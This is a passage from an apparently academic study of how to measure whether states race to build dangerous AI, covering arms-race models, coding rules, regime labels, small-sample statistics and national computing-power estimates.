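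Calls for restraint need the same care, because a company can support a slowdown without slowing down. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, report that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called in September 2026 for slower development so that safety work could catch up, and that other American AI leaders supported him. Later that month, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan points out that it commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't address how fast they develop AI. If the companies keep to it, the accord is evidence about how much risk they accept but not about their speed.

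### Two budgets that grow by 30 percent

Researchers on arms races have struggled for a century to tell whether a state is reacting to a rival. Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War, described an arms race with two equations, one for each side. If country A has x arms and country B has y arms, A's equation is

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

The left side is the rate at which A's arms change. The first term on the right, ky, is A's reaction to B's arms. The second, ax, is what Richardson called fatigue, the cost and weariness of keeping up a large force, which slows growth. The last, g, is a constant for grievance, which makes A arm even if B has no arms. If both sides have 100 units of arms, k is 0.3, a is 0.1 and g is 5, then A adds arms at a rate of 30 − 10 + 5, or 25 units a year. B has an equation of the same form with its own numbers.

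Richardson tested his model on the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914. Spending grew exponentially, as it can in the model, and he took this as support. But as Smith explains, exponential growth can also come from processes inside each country, such as pressure from its arms industry, or from both countries reacting to a third.

AI budgets could mislead a researcher in the same way. In the table, two states each start with a budget of 100. In the middle column, each state raises its budget by 30 percent a year for domestic reasons and ignores the other. In the right-hand column, each state raises its budget by 30 percent of the other's budget from the year before.

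| Year | Each state's budget, domestic reasons only | Each state's budget, reaction to the other |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 130 | 130 |
| 2 | 169 | 169 |
| 3 | 220 | 220 |

The columns are identical because the two budgets are always equal, so 30 percent of one's own budget is also 30 percent of the other's. No statistical method can separate the two explanations using these numbers.

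Unequal budgets are more informative. If A starts at 100 and B at 50, domestic growth takes them to 169 and 84.5 after two years, so A still has twice as much as B. If they are reacting to each other, they reach 139 and 114.5, because B is responding to a larger budget than A is. In real data, though, B might also catch up because its economy is growing faster.

An unexpected event that directly affects only one state makes a better test. Suppose both states start at 100 again, and in year 2 a deadlock in A's parliament holds A's budget at 130. B's budget still reaches 220 in year 3 if it is growing for domestic reasons, but only 208 if B is reacting to A. The event must have nothing to do with B, which rules out a worldwide chip shortage because it would affect both states.

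Timing also depends on how quickly states react. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (2026) presents a version of Richardson's equations in which each side responds to what the other had some time earlier, and notes that he wrote for an era when people measured arms races in years. If governments respond to AI news within months, both moves can fall in the same row of a country-year table, which hides their order. A state may also act on what it expects its rival to do, so its reaction comes before the rival's move. Coders should therefore record exact dates where they can.

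This method's record with military spending isn't encouraging. According to Smith, most surveys find only limited evidence of stable reactions between pairs of countries. India and Pakistan looked like an exception from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seems to have ended after that, around the time both became nuclear powers. Estimates also depend on which spending measure and even which exchange rate researchers choose, and they can keep trying combinations until one confirms what they already believed. A study of AI will have far fewer than 36 years of data, so it will have to rely heavily on documents.

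Public statements are the weakest documentary evidence. James Lewis observes in a commentary for the Center for European Policy Analysis that people usually declare an arms race to press for more spending, criticize incumbents or appeal for measures to reduce risk. A leader who mentions China in a budget speech may only want the budget to pass. Papers that officials wrote for each other before the decision are better evidence, especially if they cite a particular act by the rival and the decision follows soon afterwards. Another test is whether the state slowed down when it learned that the rival was further behind than it had thought.

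### What formal models treat as racing

Richardson's equations do not account for whether weapons endanger the state that builds them. This danger is central to models of AI races, and each model needs a definition of what a racing player does.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes an early model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level. For example, a team with a capability of 0.8 and a safety level of 0.5 scores 0.3. It loses to a team with a capability of 0.6 and a safety level of 0.2, which scores 0.4 and has an 80 percent chance of causing a disaster.

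Suppose capabilities range from 0 to 1, no team knows its own capability or any rival's, and each team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Two teams would then each choose a safety level of 0.5, and five teams would each choose 0.2. A team with no competitors would win whatever it did, so it would have no reason to choose a level below 1. In this model, the third attribute is exactly the distance between a team's safety level and 1, but nobody knows what level a real country would choose if it had no competitors.

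Emery-Xu and colleagues adapt this model to two states and add luck, so the state with the lower score can still win. They find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. *To regulate or not* (2019) reduces a developer's choice to following safety procedures or ignoring them and moving faster. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), racing means deploying early, because players who fear coming second act as if there were no shared risk.

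The 2026 models differ even more. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state either pauses or races, and racing means continuing with standard safety, at an assumed 15 percent risk of catastrophe. In Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Fudenberg and Koh's firms choose a speed from 0 to 1 while safety research advances at a fixed rate, and there is danger only when the leading firm's AI is ahead of safety research. Gan keeps safety effort fixed and lets each company choose how much of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable.

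| Model | The racing choice | What a coder would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | A lower safety level | Precautions skipped or weakened |
| *To regulate or not* | Ignoring safety procedures | Breaches of a set procedure |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Less investment in safety by a state | Public money for safety work |
| *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* | Early deployment | Release dates compared with plans |
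| Roussel and colleagues | Not pausing | Whether a moratorium is in force |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | More resources for speed, fewer for safety | How budgets and staff are split |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Faster development | Capability gains, including unreleased models |
| Gan | More computing power for capability research | Each use's share of computing power |

These choices can give opposite answers about the same two states. Suppose one state doubles its AI budget and keeps spending 10 percent of it on safety, while another keeps its budget flat but cuts the safety share from 20 percent to 5 percent. The first is racing if we measure speed, but the second is if we measure the split between speed and safety. Roussel and colleagues' test counts both as racing because neither has paused. It would count a state that hasn't paused as racing even if that state had never thought about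 a rival.

Some results also show that easy indicators can mislead. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that more resources per firm always bring powerful AI sooner but can raise or lower the danger, depending on the size of the market. A large budget is therefore poor evidence of accepted risk. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's equilibria, the leader holds back while the follower develops at full speed until it catches up, so a fast follower doesn't prove that restraint has failed. They also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide what their unreleased models can do. A coder who looks only at public releases will miss those hidden capabilities.

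### Where "dangerous" begins

Most of these models concern a disaster that harms everyone, such as the loss of control over a very capable AI. This is narrower than the everyday meaning of "dangerous". *Artificial Intelligence 'Arms Dynamics'* (Shkurti Özdemir, 2024) studies military AI, including drones that can operate without a human pilot. These drones are dangerous to the people they target, but a dataset that included them would largely measure weapons procurement. A study of racing toward catastrophic AI should exclude them or record them in a separate column.

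The study then needs a threshold above which a system counts as dangerous. The simplest threshold is based on the amount of computing used in training. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Researchers can apply a number like this to every country in the same way, and can sometimes estimate how much computing a model's training took from its developer's hardware. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so a fixed threshold will miss a growing number of dangerous models each year. If researchers keep changing the threshold to compensate, scores from different years will no longer be comparable.

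Capability tests are a more direct measure of how dangerous a model is. A tester might check whether a model can break into a well-defended computer network, or do the work of an AI researcher without help. But outside testers won't have access to a secret military model. Results also depend on how hard the testers try and what tools they give the model, so two laboratories can reach different conclusions about the same model.

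Some developers publish thresholds at which they promise extra safeguards. They know their models better than outsiders do, but each company sets its own threshold and can change it. A company that sets a high threshold, or none, will never appear to have built anything dangerous. If researchers used these thresholds to rate countries, those with the most careful companies would appear to be racing the most.

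Capability is the best basis for the definition, with computing power as a substitute where no one has tested the model. A developer's own threshold is more useful as evidence that it accepted a risk. A company that knowingly crosses its threshold without the safeguards it promised has taken a risk it had judged too high, and outsiders don't have to decide where the threshold should have been.

None of these lines accounts for progress in safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, an AI is dangerous only until safety research catches up with it. A model that was reckless to train in 2026 might be routine to train in 2032. The coder should judge each decision by what people knew about safety at the time, and record the date of the test or threshold used.

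### Are the United States and China racing?

Many writers treat the race as a fact. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models a geopolitical race with the United States and China as the main players. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also presumes that the race is between these two countries. Späth thinks that coming first matters in the contest between the United States and China. His subtitle, "The Race That Isn't One", refers to most other countries, which he thinks are playing a different game.

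Lewis disagrees, arguing that AI is a software tool rather than a weapon, that dozens of private companies develop it mainly for profit, and that there is no agreed way to measure who is ahead. Shkurti Özdemir prefers the term "arms competition" because she thinks an arms race would involve a high possibility of war and neither government wants one in the near future.

The two sides disagree less about the facts than it seems. Lewis accepts that China believes it must surpass the United States, that Washington sees a need to respond, and that neither will enter security negotiations, all of which Ferguson could use in his own argument. But if a race requires states to stockpile weapons and AI isn't a weapon, no amount of AI spending could convince Lewis that the two countries are racing. If unregulated rivalry is enough, they have been racing since they became rivals in AI, whatever their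 reasons for building it. Root assumes a race to study how players should behave in it, so his model can't show whether one exists. Under Shkurti Özdemir's definition, a border crisis could turn the competition into a race even if neither country changed its AI program.

The definition with three attributes leaves open whether a country is racing, and a coder has to answer that separately for each country and each year. One state can race while the other doesn't, as the United States did against a German bomb program that was making little progress. Evidence can then test Lewis's point about profit. If American companies would have built the same models just as fast without China, and the US government did nothing to hurry them because of China, the United States wasn't racing. Shkurti Özdemir concludes that external threats and domestic motives both play a part, but that the main driver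 is the advance of technology itself. If she is right, much of the growth in both countries' programs would have happened without the rivalry, and a coder should look for racing in the particular decisions that a rival changed.

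## Deciding whose behaviour to code and which states to compare

Suppose that in March a company releases a model early because a foreign competitor is about to release a better one. In June its government cancels a testing rule for the same reason, and in November voters replace that government. A dataset could record these events in one row for the country, or in separate rows for each of the two leaders, each of the country's AI companies, or each of the two decisions.

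### Four possible rows

The state-year is the usual choice because regime labels, national income and most other variables are already recorded by state and year. It can test the broadest claim, that personalist autocracies spend more of their years racing than other states. But it would reduce the example to a single row marked "raced", which wouldn't show that a company made one decision and a government the other, or which leader was in office.

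A row for each leader's term suits arguments about the leader's own incentives, such as the claim that an unchecked ruler takes bigger risks because he loses less if they go wrong. But terms vary greatly in length. Five new prime ministers took office in Britain between 2016 and 2024, while Xi Jinping led China throughout, so Britain would have five rows and China one. Xi's row would also combine years when he had rivals in the party with years when he had hardly any.

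A developer-year is one AI company or laboratory in one calendar year. This unit captures differences within a country, such as when one American company pauses and another speeds up. Researchers can also use it to test whether companies under an unchecked ruler hurry because they fear refusing him. But it leaves out a government's own acts, such as dropping a testing rule, and every company in a country has the same regime label.

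If each row is a single decision, it can include the date, who decided, the rival's act that came before it, and the names of anyone who could have blocked it. This allows the most direct test of the argument about constraints, because the researcher can check whether leaders were more cautious when somebody had a veto. But a list of decisions has no rows for states that did nothing. One remedy is to start from events rather than decisions. Each time a developer anywhere releases a much more capable model, the coder checks what every other state in the study did over the next six months and enters "no change" for those that did nothing new.

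The best plan is to record each occasion and decision first, then total them by state-year for the main comparison, because nobody can recover individual decisions from state-year totals.

### When a company's act counts as its government's

Companies do most AI development, so the coder needs an attribution rule, a written rule that says when a company's act counts as the act of its state. Four grades cover most cases:

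1. The state orders the act. An official with authority over the company tells it what to do.
2. The state funds the act. Public money pays for this particular speed-up, and the officials who approve it know what it is for.
3. The state permits the act. The company needs an approval or exemption and gets one.
4. The state fails to stop the act. Officials know about it and have the legal power to prevent it, but do nothing.

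If none of these applies, the act belongs to the company alone.

Suppose three companies each cut a planned safety test from eight weeks to two because a foreign competitor has released a stronger model. The first is a private American laboratory spending its investors' money. The United States requires no federal licence to release an AI model, so at most the government failed to stop the laboratory. A Pentagon contract to use the laboratory's existing models doesn't change that, but a contract that pays extra for early delivery would raise the grade to "funds".

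The second company is a private Chinese developer. Since 2023, China has required companies to register many public chatbots with regulators before launch, so if this company's chatbot goes on sale, the grade is "permits". If the company only uses the model internally, the grade may fall to "fails to stop". The grade would rise to "orders" if an official had phoned to demand an earlier launch, but the coder might never learn of the call.

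The third is a Gulf company that the state owns and funds, so the grade is at least "funds". Ownership doesn't prove the state gave an order, since a government can own an airline without choosing its routes. For the top grade, the coder needs evidence that a ruler, a minister or a board acting for them chose to shorten the test.

So the coder gives three different grades to the same behaviour. The table uses invented numbers to show how this can affect a comparison. In it, companies commit twelve acts of racing in a market democracy, seven in a one-party state and three in a Gulf monarchy.

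| Acts that count as the state's | Market democracy | One-party state | Gulf monarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Ordered or funded | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Ordered, funded or permitted | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| All of these, plus acts the state failed to stop | 12 | 7 | 3 |

The market democracy doesn't race at all under the strictest rule, but it races more than the other two combined under the loosest. The companies behave identically in every row, so a researcher who reports only one row largely determines the answer by choosing that row.

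The coder should therefore record the grade of every act, and the researcher should report the regime comparison at all four cut-offs. The main result should count a permit only if officials waived or shortened the normal procedure. If every permit counted, a country that registers all chatbots would look responsible for every launch.

Inaction needs a similar limit. Almost any government could pass a law against almost anything, so "fails to stop" can cover everything that happens in a country. But if the coder ignores inaction, the data will omit cases where a government refuses to regulate because of a rival. A sensible compromise is to count inaction only when officials considered a specific restriction and rejected it, and to code that rejection as the government's own decision.

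Some acts involve two states. If an American company trains a model in a Gulf data centre, the Gulf government may have paid for the building and the US government may have approved the chip exports. The coder should grade each government separately and mark both entries as belonging to the same training run, so that nobody counts it twice.

### Which states belong in the comparison

The comparison set is the group of states included in the data because they could have raced, whether or not they did. For AI, it could include every state, the states able to train large models, or only the states at the frontier, whose developers build the most capable models. Researchers on nuclear weapons face the same choice when they limit their data to "proliferation-relevant" states.

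Suppose that ten states can train large models. Three are personalist autocracies, and all three race. Of the other seven, two race. Suppose also that the world has 179 states, of which 44 are personalist, and that only the five racing states have reached the frontier.

| Comparison set | Personalist states that race | Other states that race |
|---|---|---|
| All states | 3 of 44 (7 percent) | 2 of 135 (1 percent) |
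| States able to train large models | 3 of 3 (100 percent) | 2 of 7 (29 percent) |
| States at the frontier | 3 of 3 (100 percent) | 2 of 2 (100 percent) |

If the data include all states, most of the zeros come from countries that couldn't race, and each group's percentage depends on how many such countries it contains. If the data include only frontier states, the difference between regimes disappears because the sample leaves out the five states that could have raced and didn't. All five are non-personalist, and without them the researcher can't see that most non-personalist states able to race held back.

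The middle set is the best of the three, but the test of a state's ability to race must not depend on whether it has raced. If the coder selects states that own many advanced chips today, the study will leave out any rich state that decided not to buy them. Norway, for example, could buy a great deal of computing power because it has cheap hydroelectric power and a very large state investment fund, and whether it chooses to do so is part of what the study is meant to explain. Wealth, electricity supply and the number of trained researchers, all measured before the study period begins, make a better test.

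If the main comparison includes a poor state that tried to race and failed but leaves out equally poor states that never tried, that state's regime type will look more prone to racing than it is. Researchers can avoid this bias by including the whole group of similar states or by analysing the failed attempt separately.

### Earlier comparisons of regimes on AI

Several researchers have compared democracies and autocracies on AI outcomes other than racing. Filgueiras (2022), in *The politics of AI*, studied 30 developing countries and found that the authoritarian ones did better at AI development. He used fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis, which scores each country's membership in categories such as "democratic" from 0 to 1, then looks for combinations of conditions that go with the outcome. A country can develop AI quickly without a rival in mind and without taking extra risk, so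 this outcome covers at most the first of the three attributes of racing. The sample also excludes the United States, because it covers only developing countries.

Unver and Ertan's *Politics of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* asks whether authoritarian countries import AI from China and democracies import it from the United States, and finds that both suppliers export to both kinds of country. *Democratization, state capacity and developmental correlates of international artificial intelligence trade* examines importers between 2010 and 2020 and reports that the loss of democracy others had blamed on Chinese AI also appears among buyers of American AI. Both papers study buyers, and a country that buys a finished system is adopting AI rather than racing to build it.

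*Exploring National Artificial Intelligence Policy Trajectories Through Democracy* (McIlvaney, 2025), an undergraduate thesis, counted the national AI policies of 69 countries and compared the counts with V-Dem's index of electoral democracy. The relationship wasn't statistically significant. Even a clear result would have been hard to interpret, because a country with ten ethics guidelines would score higher than a country with one emergency program to build a dangerous model. *Democracy and AI Acceptance* (Kiss and Rosa-García) used surveys from 47 countries and found that people in more democratic countries were less accepting of AI and trusted it less. These attitudes might affect how much pressure a government feels to slow down, but they don't measure what the government does.

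| Study | Outcome | Sample | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filgueiras | AI development | 30 developing countries | Authoritarian countries do better |
| Unver and Ertan | Imports of AI from the US or China | Importing countries | Both export to both regime types |
| McIlvaney | Number of national AI policies | 69 countries | No significant relationship |
| Kiss and Rosa-García | Public acceptance of AI and trust in it | 47 countries | Lower in more democratic countries |

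McIlvaney also reads Filgueiras as showing that less democratic countries tend to write AI policies with fewer regulatory barriers. Having fewer barriers comes closer to accepted risk, but it doesn't show that a country removed any because of a rival, since it may never have had them.

### How little ten states can show

Those samples are fairly large because almost any country can have an AI policy or public opinion about AI, but far fewer can train a large model. In the invented example of ten states, all three personalist states race and only two of the other seven do, which looks like a huge difference.

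Fisher's exact test calculates how often chance alone would produce a pattern at least this strong. If five of the ten states race, there are 252 ways to choose those five, and 21 of them include all three personalist states. The one-sided p-value, which counts only patterns in the predicted direction, is therefore 21/252, or 0.083. This is above the usual cut-off of 0.05, even though all three personalist states in the data raced. A two-sided test, which also counts the 21 patterns in which no personalist state races, gives 0.167.

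Recoding a single state can change the result substantially. The one-sided p-value falls to 0.033 if the coder decides that one of the two non-personalist racers was only competing hard, and rises to 0.333 if the coder instead decides that one of the personalist states wasn't racing.

Adding more years of data on the same states provides little new evidence if their behaviour rarely changes. If each of ten states keeps behaving the same way for ten years, the table has 100 rows, and a test that treats the rows as independent gives a p-value of about one in 600 billion, even though the researcher has observed only ten governments. A standard correction divides the number of rows by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of years per state and r is the correlation between different years in the same state. With ten years and a correlation of 0.9, the 100 rows count as about 11 independent ones.

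Even the ten states aren't fully independent. Racing is by definition a response to a rival, so if the United States speeds up and China follows, their two entries partly record the same event. Fisher's test assumes that each state's behaviour is independent of the others', so the p-value of 0.083 is less trustworthy than it looks.

### How current datasets label the main AI states

With so few states to compare, the regime labels matter as much as how racing is coded. Nord and colleagues give these labels for the end of 2025.

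| V-Dem category | States |
|---|---|
| Liberal democracy | Germany, Japan, South Korea, France (possibly electoral) |
| Electoral democracy | United States, United Kingdom, Canada, Israel (all possibly liberal) |
| Electoral autocracy | India, Russia |
| Closed autocracy | China, United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Qatar |

The United States lost its label as a liberal democracy in 2025, for the first time in over 50 years. Its score on the liberal democracy index, which includes checks on the executive, fell from 0.75 to 0.57. V-Dem's steering committee notes that only 36 of 25,464 country-years since 1789 show a larger one-year drop.

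Reclassifying the United States as no longer a liberal democracy doesn't affect a comparison of democracies with two kinds of autocracy, because it is still a democracy, but it does move one of the most important AI states into the other group when liberal democracies are compared with everyone else. Four of V-Dem's principal investigators warn in a commentary on the report that the boundaries between categories are arbitrary and that countries on opposite sides of one can be quite similar, so it makes sense to use the underlying scores as well. For example, the theory about unchecked leaders concerns constraints on the executive, and V-Dem's measure of legislative constraints on the US executive fell by a third in 2025 while its measures of elections held steady.

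Classifying China as a closed autocracy doesn't settle whether it is personalist. The *Autocratic Regime Data Set* by Geddes and colleagues ends in 2010, two years before Xi took over the party, and codes China as a party regime in that year. Blattman and colleagues describe a loss of institutional checks, and Science Norway's *This type of dictator is becoming more common* reports that power has passed from the party leadership to Xi. A researcher who carries the 2010 label forward will count China as institutionalized, while one who follows these descriptions will probably count it as personalist.

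No comparable label exists for the United States. The online dataset *Personalism in Dictatorships* includes only leaders of countries that V-Dem classifies as autocracies. Two of the scholars behind the older dataset have, however, discussed personalism in American politics in interviews with the European Center for Populism Studies. In *The Rise of Personalist Leaders Is Fueling Unpredictable Global Conflict*, Erica Frantz argues that by 2024 Donald Trump had the Republican Party "fully under his control". In *The Most Troubling Aspect of Trump 2.0*, Joseph Wright is most worried about Trump's personal control over the security forces. These are expert opinions, and neither scholar offers a score that a researcher could compare with China's.

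Our World in Data's *Presidentialism index (central estimate)* (2026) does cover both countries on the same scale. It reproduces a V-Dem index of how far one person holds power and resists delegating it, with values from 1789 to 2025. It's a rougher measure than the eight questions about dictators, but a researcher can use it without first deciding whether a country is an autocracy.

To see how much the labels matter, suppose that the two non-personalist racers in the ten-state example are the United States and China.

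| Labels | Personalist states that race | Other states that race | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 3 of 3 | 2 of 7 | 0.083 |
| China becomes personalist | 4 of 4 | 1 of 6 | 0.024 |
| China and the US both become personalist | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.004 |
| One of the original three loses the label | 2 of 2 | 3 of 8 | 0.222 |

Every state's AI policy is the same in all four rows. A coder who knows which states race could easily, if unintentionally, find reasons to choose the regime label that fits the theory. Coders should therefore assign regime labels before anyone codes racing, and preferably different people should do the two tasks.

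### Other ways to test the argument

One alternative is to follow the same country as its regime changes, which holds its size, location and much of its economy constant. But AI changes in the meantime, and the country's leader may too. In 2025, American checks on the executive weakened sharply, a new president took office, and AI models became much more capable. If American racing increased, any of the three could be the reason.

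Comparing the change with changes in countries whose regimes stayed the same removes part of the problem. If a hypothetical racing score rises from 2 to 5 in the United States and from 1 to 3 in France, the extra American increase is one point rather than three. This assumes that the United States would otherwise have changed as much as France did, which is doubtful. China is even harder to assess because Xi gained much of his power before advanced AI existed, so there is little earlier behaviour to compare.

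Data on developers provide many more observations than data on states. They can show whether companies speed up after a competitor's release, or whether companies with government contracts cut more tests than those without. But they don't add more regimes to compare, since twenty American laboratories still work under one government. A researcher studying regime type has to treat those laboratories as a group.

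Case studies cover fewer cases in more detail. A researcher might reconstruct how one government responded to a rival's new model, including who wanted to wait, whether they could have stopped the leader, and what happened to them afterwards. If an adviser with a real veto delayed a launch, that supports the argument about constraints more directly than a regime label does. But one such case can't show how often advisers delay launches, and researchers are more likely to hear about the advisers who kept their jobs.

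Experiments can provide hundreds of independent decisions. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 online participants played companies racing in pairs to develop a technology. In each round, a player chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a one-in-five chance of ending it. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players shared the prize.

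The winner, or both players if they tied, might then suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned. The chance rose with how often that player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 40 percent chance of a setback.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions, and the data supported neither. Players chose Unsafe about as often with a maximum risk of 90 percent as with 60 percent, and their general appetite for risk, measured in a separate task, didn't predict their choices. In analyses added later, when a player had just chosen Safe and was level with the rival, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe.

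The evidence on falling behind is weaker, despite the paper's title. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further ahead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of choosing Unsafe in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048), but the association was not significant in a similar version (p = 0.113). It also may not be causal, because a player's position in the race depends on their own earlier choices.

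The experiment didn't compare regimes, and every participant had a rival, so it can't show how much risk people would accept without one. A new version could address both gaps by randomly assigning players to decide alone, to need the approval of two partners who share the losses, or to play with no competitor. Comparing the first two groups would show whether a veto makes people more cautious in a game. The case studies would need to examine whether a veto has the same effect on a leader who can imprison the partners.

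## Measuring effort through computing power and public money

Governments leave a less complete record of their risky choices than players in an experiment do. The easiest parts of that record to count are computing power and public money. Both can show whether a country's AI development sped up, which is the first attribute of racing, but they are much weaker evidence about why it sped up.

### What researchers can count

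The most direct measure is the number of AI chips. Because chips vary in speed, researchers usually convert them into H100-equivalents, named after a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia. They divide a chip's peak operations per second by the H100's, so a chip half as fast counts as half an H100.

This conversion works better for training AI models than for running finished ones. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, note that Nvidia's H20, designed for the Chinese market, has a seventh of the H100's raw computing power, but its fast memory lets it run some finished models about as well. A million H20s would therefore count as about 140,000 H100s, even in a data centre where they ran models nearly as well as a million H100s would.

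Electrical capacity is easier to observe, since a large data centre needs a grid connection and is visible from the air. But inefficient chips use more power for the same work, so this measure overstates the computing power of a country that has many of them. Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *Chart of the Week*, which summarizes data from the research group Epoch AI, gives China 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number since 2022, but less than 10 percent of their computing power. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses another Epoch dataset and puts China at about 11 percent, measured in gigawatts.

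The computation used in training runs is a better measure for a study of racing than the number of chips, because it excludes chips that recommend videos or answer customers' emails. If a developer trains a model on 10,000 H100s for 90 days, and each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second at its peak but averages 40 percent of that, the run takes about 3 × 10^25 operations. Outsiders seldom know all of these numbers, and an unreleased model may leave no public record.

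The coder also has to decide which country a training run belongs to. The writer Dror Poleg uses Epoch's list of notable models and divides a multinational model equally among the countries involved. By his count, the United States and China account for nearly all the computing power used to train frontier models. If a Chinese company trains a model in Malaysia, his method counts the run as Chinese, but data on chip locations counts the chips as Malaysian.

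Company accounts also report capital spending, which covers chips, buildings and power equipment. Amazon's total includes warehouses for its shopping business, so a coder can't count all of it as AI spending.

### Two ways to estimate a country's share

Pilz and colleagues searched company announcements, existing lists of supercomputers and Epoch's list of notable models, and found about 500 individual AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025. They counted a system if its AI chips were on one campus and it had at least 1 percent of the performance of the world's leading system at the time. In March 2025, systems in the United States accounted for 75 percent of the total performance in their data, and systems in China accounted for 15 percent.

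The dataset covers an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity, and coverage varies by owner. It includes 43 percent of the H100 chips that Meta was publicly reported to have, about 5 percent of Google's and none of Apple's. It includes 3 percent of the chips reported for the Chinese company ByteDance and none of Tencent's. Estimated coverage for China as a whole is still 10 to 20 percent, much the same as elsewhere, because many Chinese owners publish a system's performance without naming its chips.

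Comparisons between years can mislead even when average coverage is similar. The Chinese systems in the dataset had 3.5 times as much computing power at the end of 2024 as a year earlier, but the market research firm IDC estimates that China's total grew to only 1.7 times its earlier level. The figures differ because the dataset's coverage of China doubled that year, from 10 to 20 percent. A coder looking for a sudden Chinese acceleration would find one in 2024, but much of it would come from the better coverage.

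Dates are a smaller problem. Pilz and colleagues usually date a system from the first public report of it, which they expect to be a few weeks to a few months late. A system that starts running in November may therefore be dated to the following year.

Epoch AI's other method starts from chip sales. For Nvidia, it takes quarterly revenue from AI chips, uses prices to estimate how many were sold, and checks the result against Nvidia's statement that it had shipped seven million chips of its two latest generations by October 2025. The method includes chips whose owners never announce them. Coverage of the early years is thin because the estimates begin in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google, and 2024 for Amazon, AMD and Huawei.

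A newer Epoch dataset combines customs records with domestic production to estimate which country the chips went to. Customs records are an imprecise source for this. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026) has to use a trade category that covers all processors and controllers, with world imports of $304 billion in 2023. Two countries' records of the same trade can also differ. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that in 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

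### The newest figures

According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including chips that China makes itself. Banyan Hill gives Epoch's yearly figures for the US share as 60 to 63 percent from 2022 to 2024, 72 percent in 2025 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026.

*Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a chart from the bank MUFG, still uses the older figure of 75 percent for the United States, with 15 percent for China, less than 5 percent for the European Union and 5 percent for everyone else. It labels these as estimates for 2025 and 2026, although they match what Pilz and colleagues found for March 2025. If the United States received at most 63 percent of new computing power through 2024, its true share in early 2025 was probably well below 75 percent. Pilz and colleagues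 counted only large clusters, which may explain part of the difference.

China's total is much less certain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic production and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and estimates about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. A ChinaTalk article published the next day based its estimate on demand and reached almost the same total.

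The agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because the second estimate depends heavily on the share of China's chips assumed to be in use at any moment. It divides the computing power that China's AI work needs, at least 558,000 H100-equivalents, by an assumed share of 20 percent to get a total of 2.8 million. But the article treats any share from 10 to 30 percent as plausible, and the total would be 5.6 million at 10 percent and 1.9 million at 30 percent.

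Much of the uncertainty about China's computing power comes from smuggling. Epoch estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of China's total. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites another estimate of more than 450,000 smuggled chips in 2024 and 2025. The investigative group C4ADS (2026) warns that its count from public documents almost certainly misses many diverted chips.

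Europe's share of computing power is small by any method. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, judge that Europe's publicly reported major AI data centres together have less computing power than a single site Amazon built for Anthropic. Europe 2031 forecasts a share of about 5 percent in 2031.

For the Gulf, data centre plans are easier to find than working chips. The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity for the Gulf* (2026) describes a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi that will include a one-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE. Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, aims for more than six gigawatts by 2034. Its latest project with Nvidia is for 84 megawatts, about 1.4 percent of that target.

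Rankings of computing power become absurd when they count planned sites as existing ones. TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* credits the United States with 39.7 million H100-equivalents, while Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's stock at 17.1 million. Mr Branding's blog post *United States Anchors the Field* (2025), which repeats the TRG ranking, gives the United Arab Emirates 23 million, about eight times ChinaTalk's estimate for China. TRG's ranking almost certainly includes unbuilt sites.

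| Place | Newest figure | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
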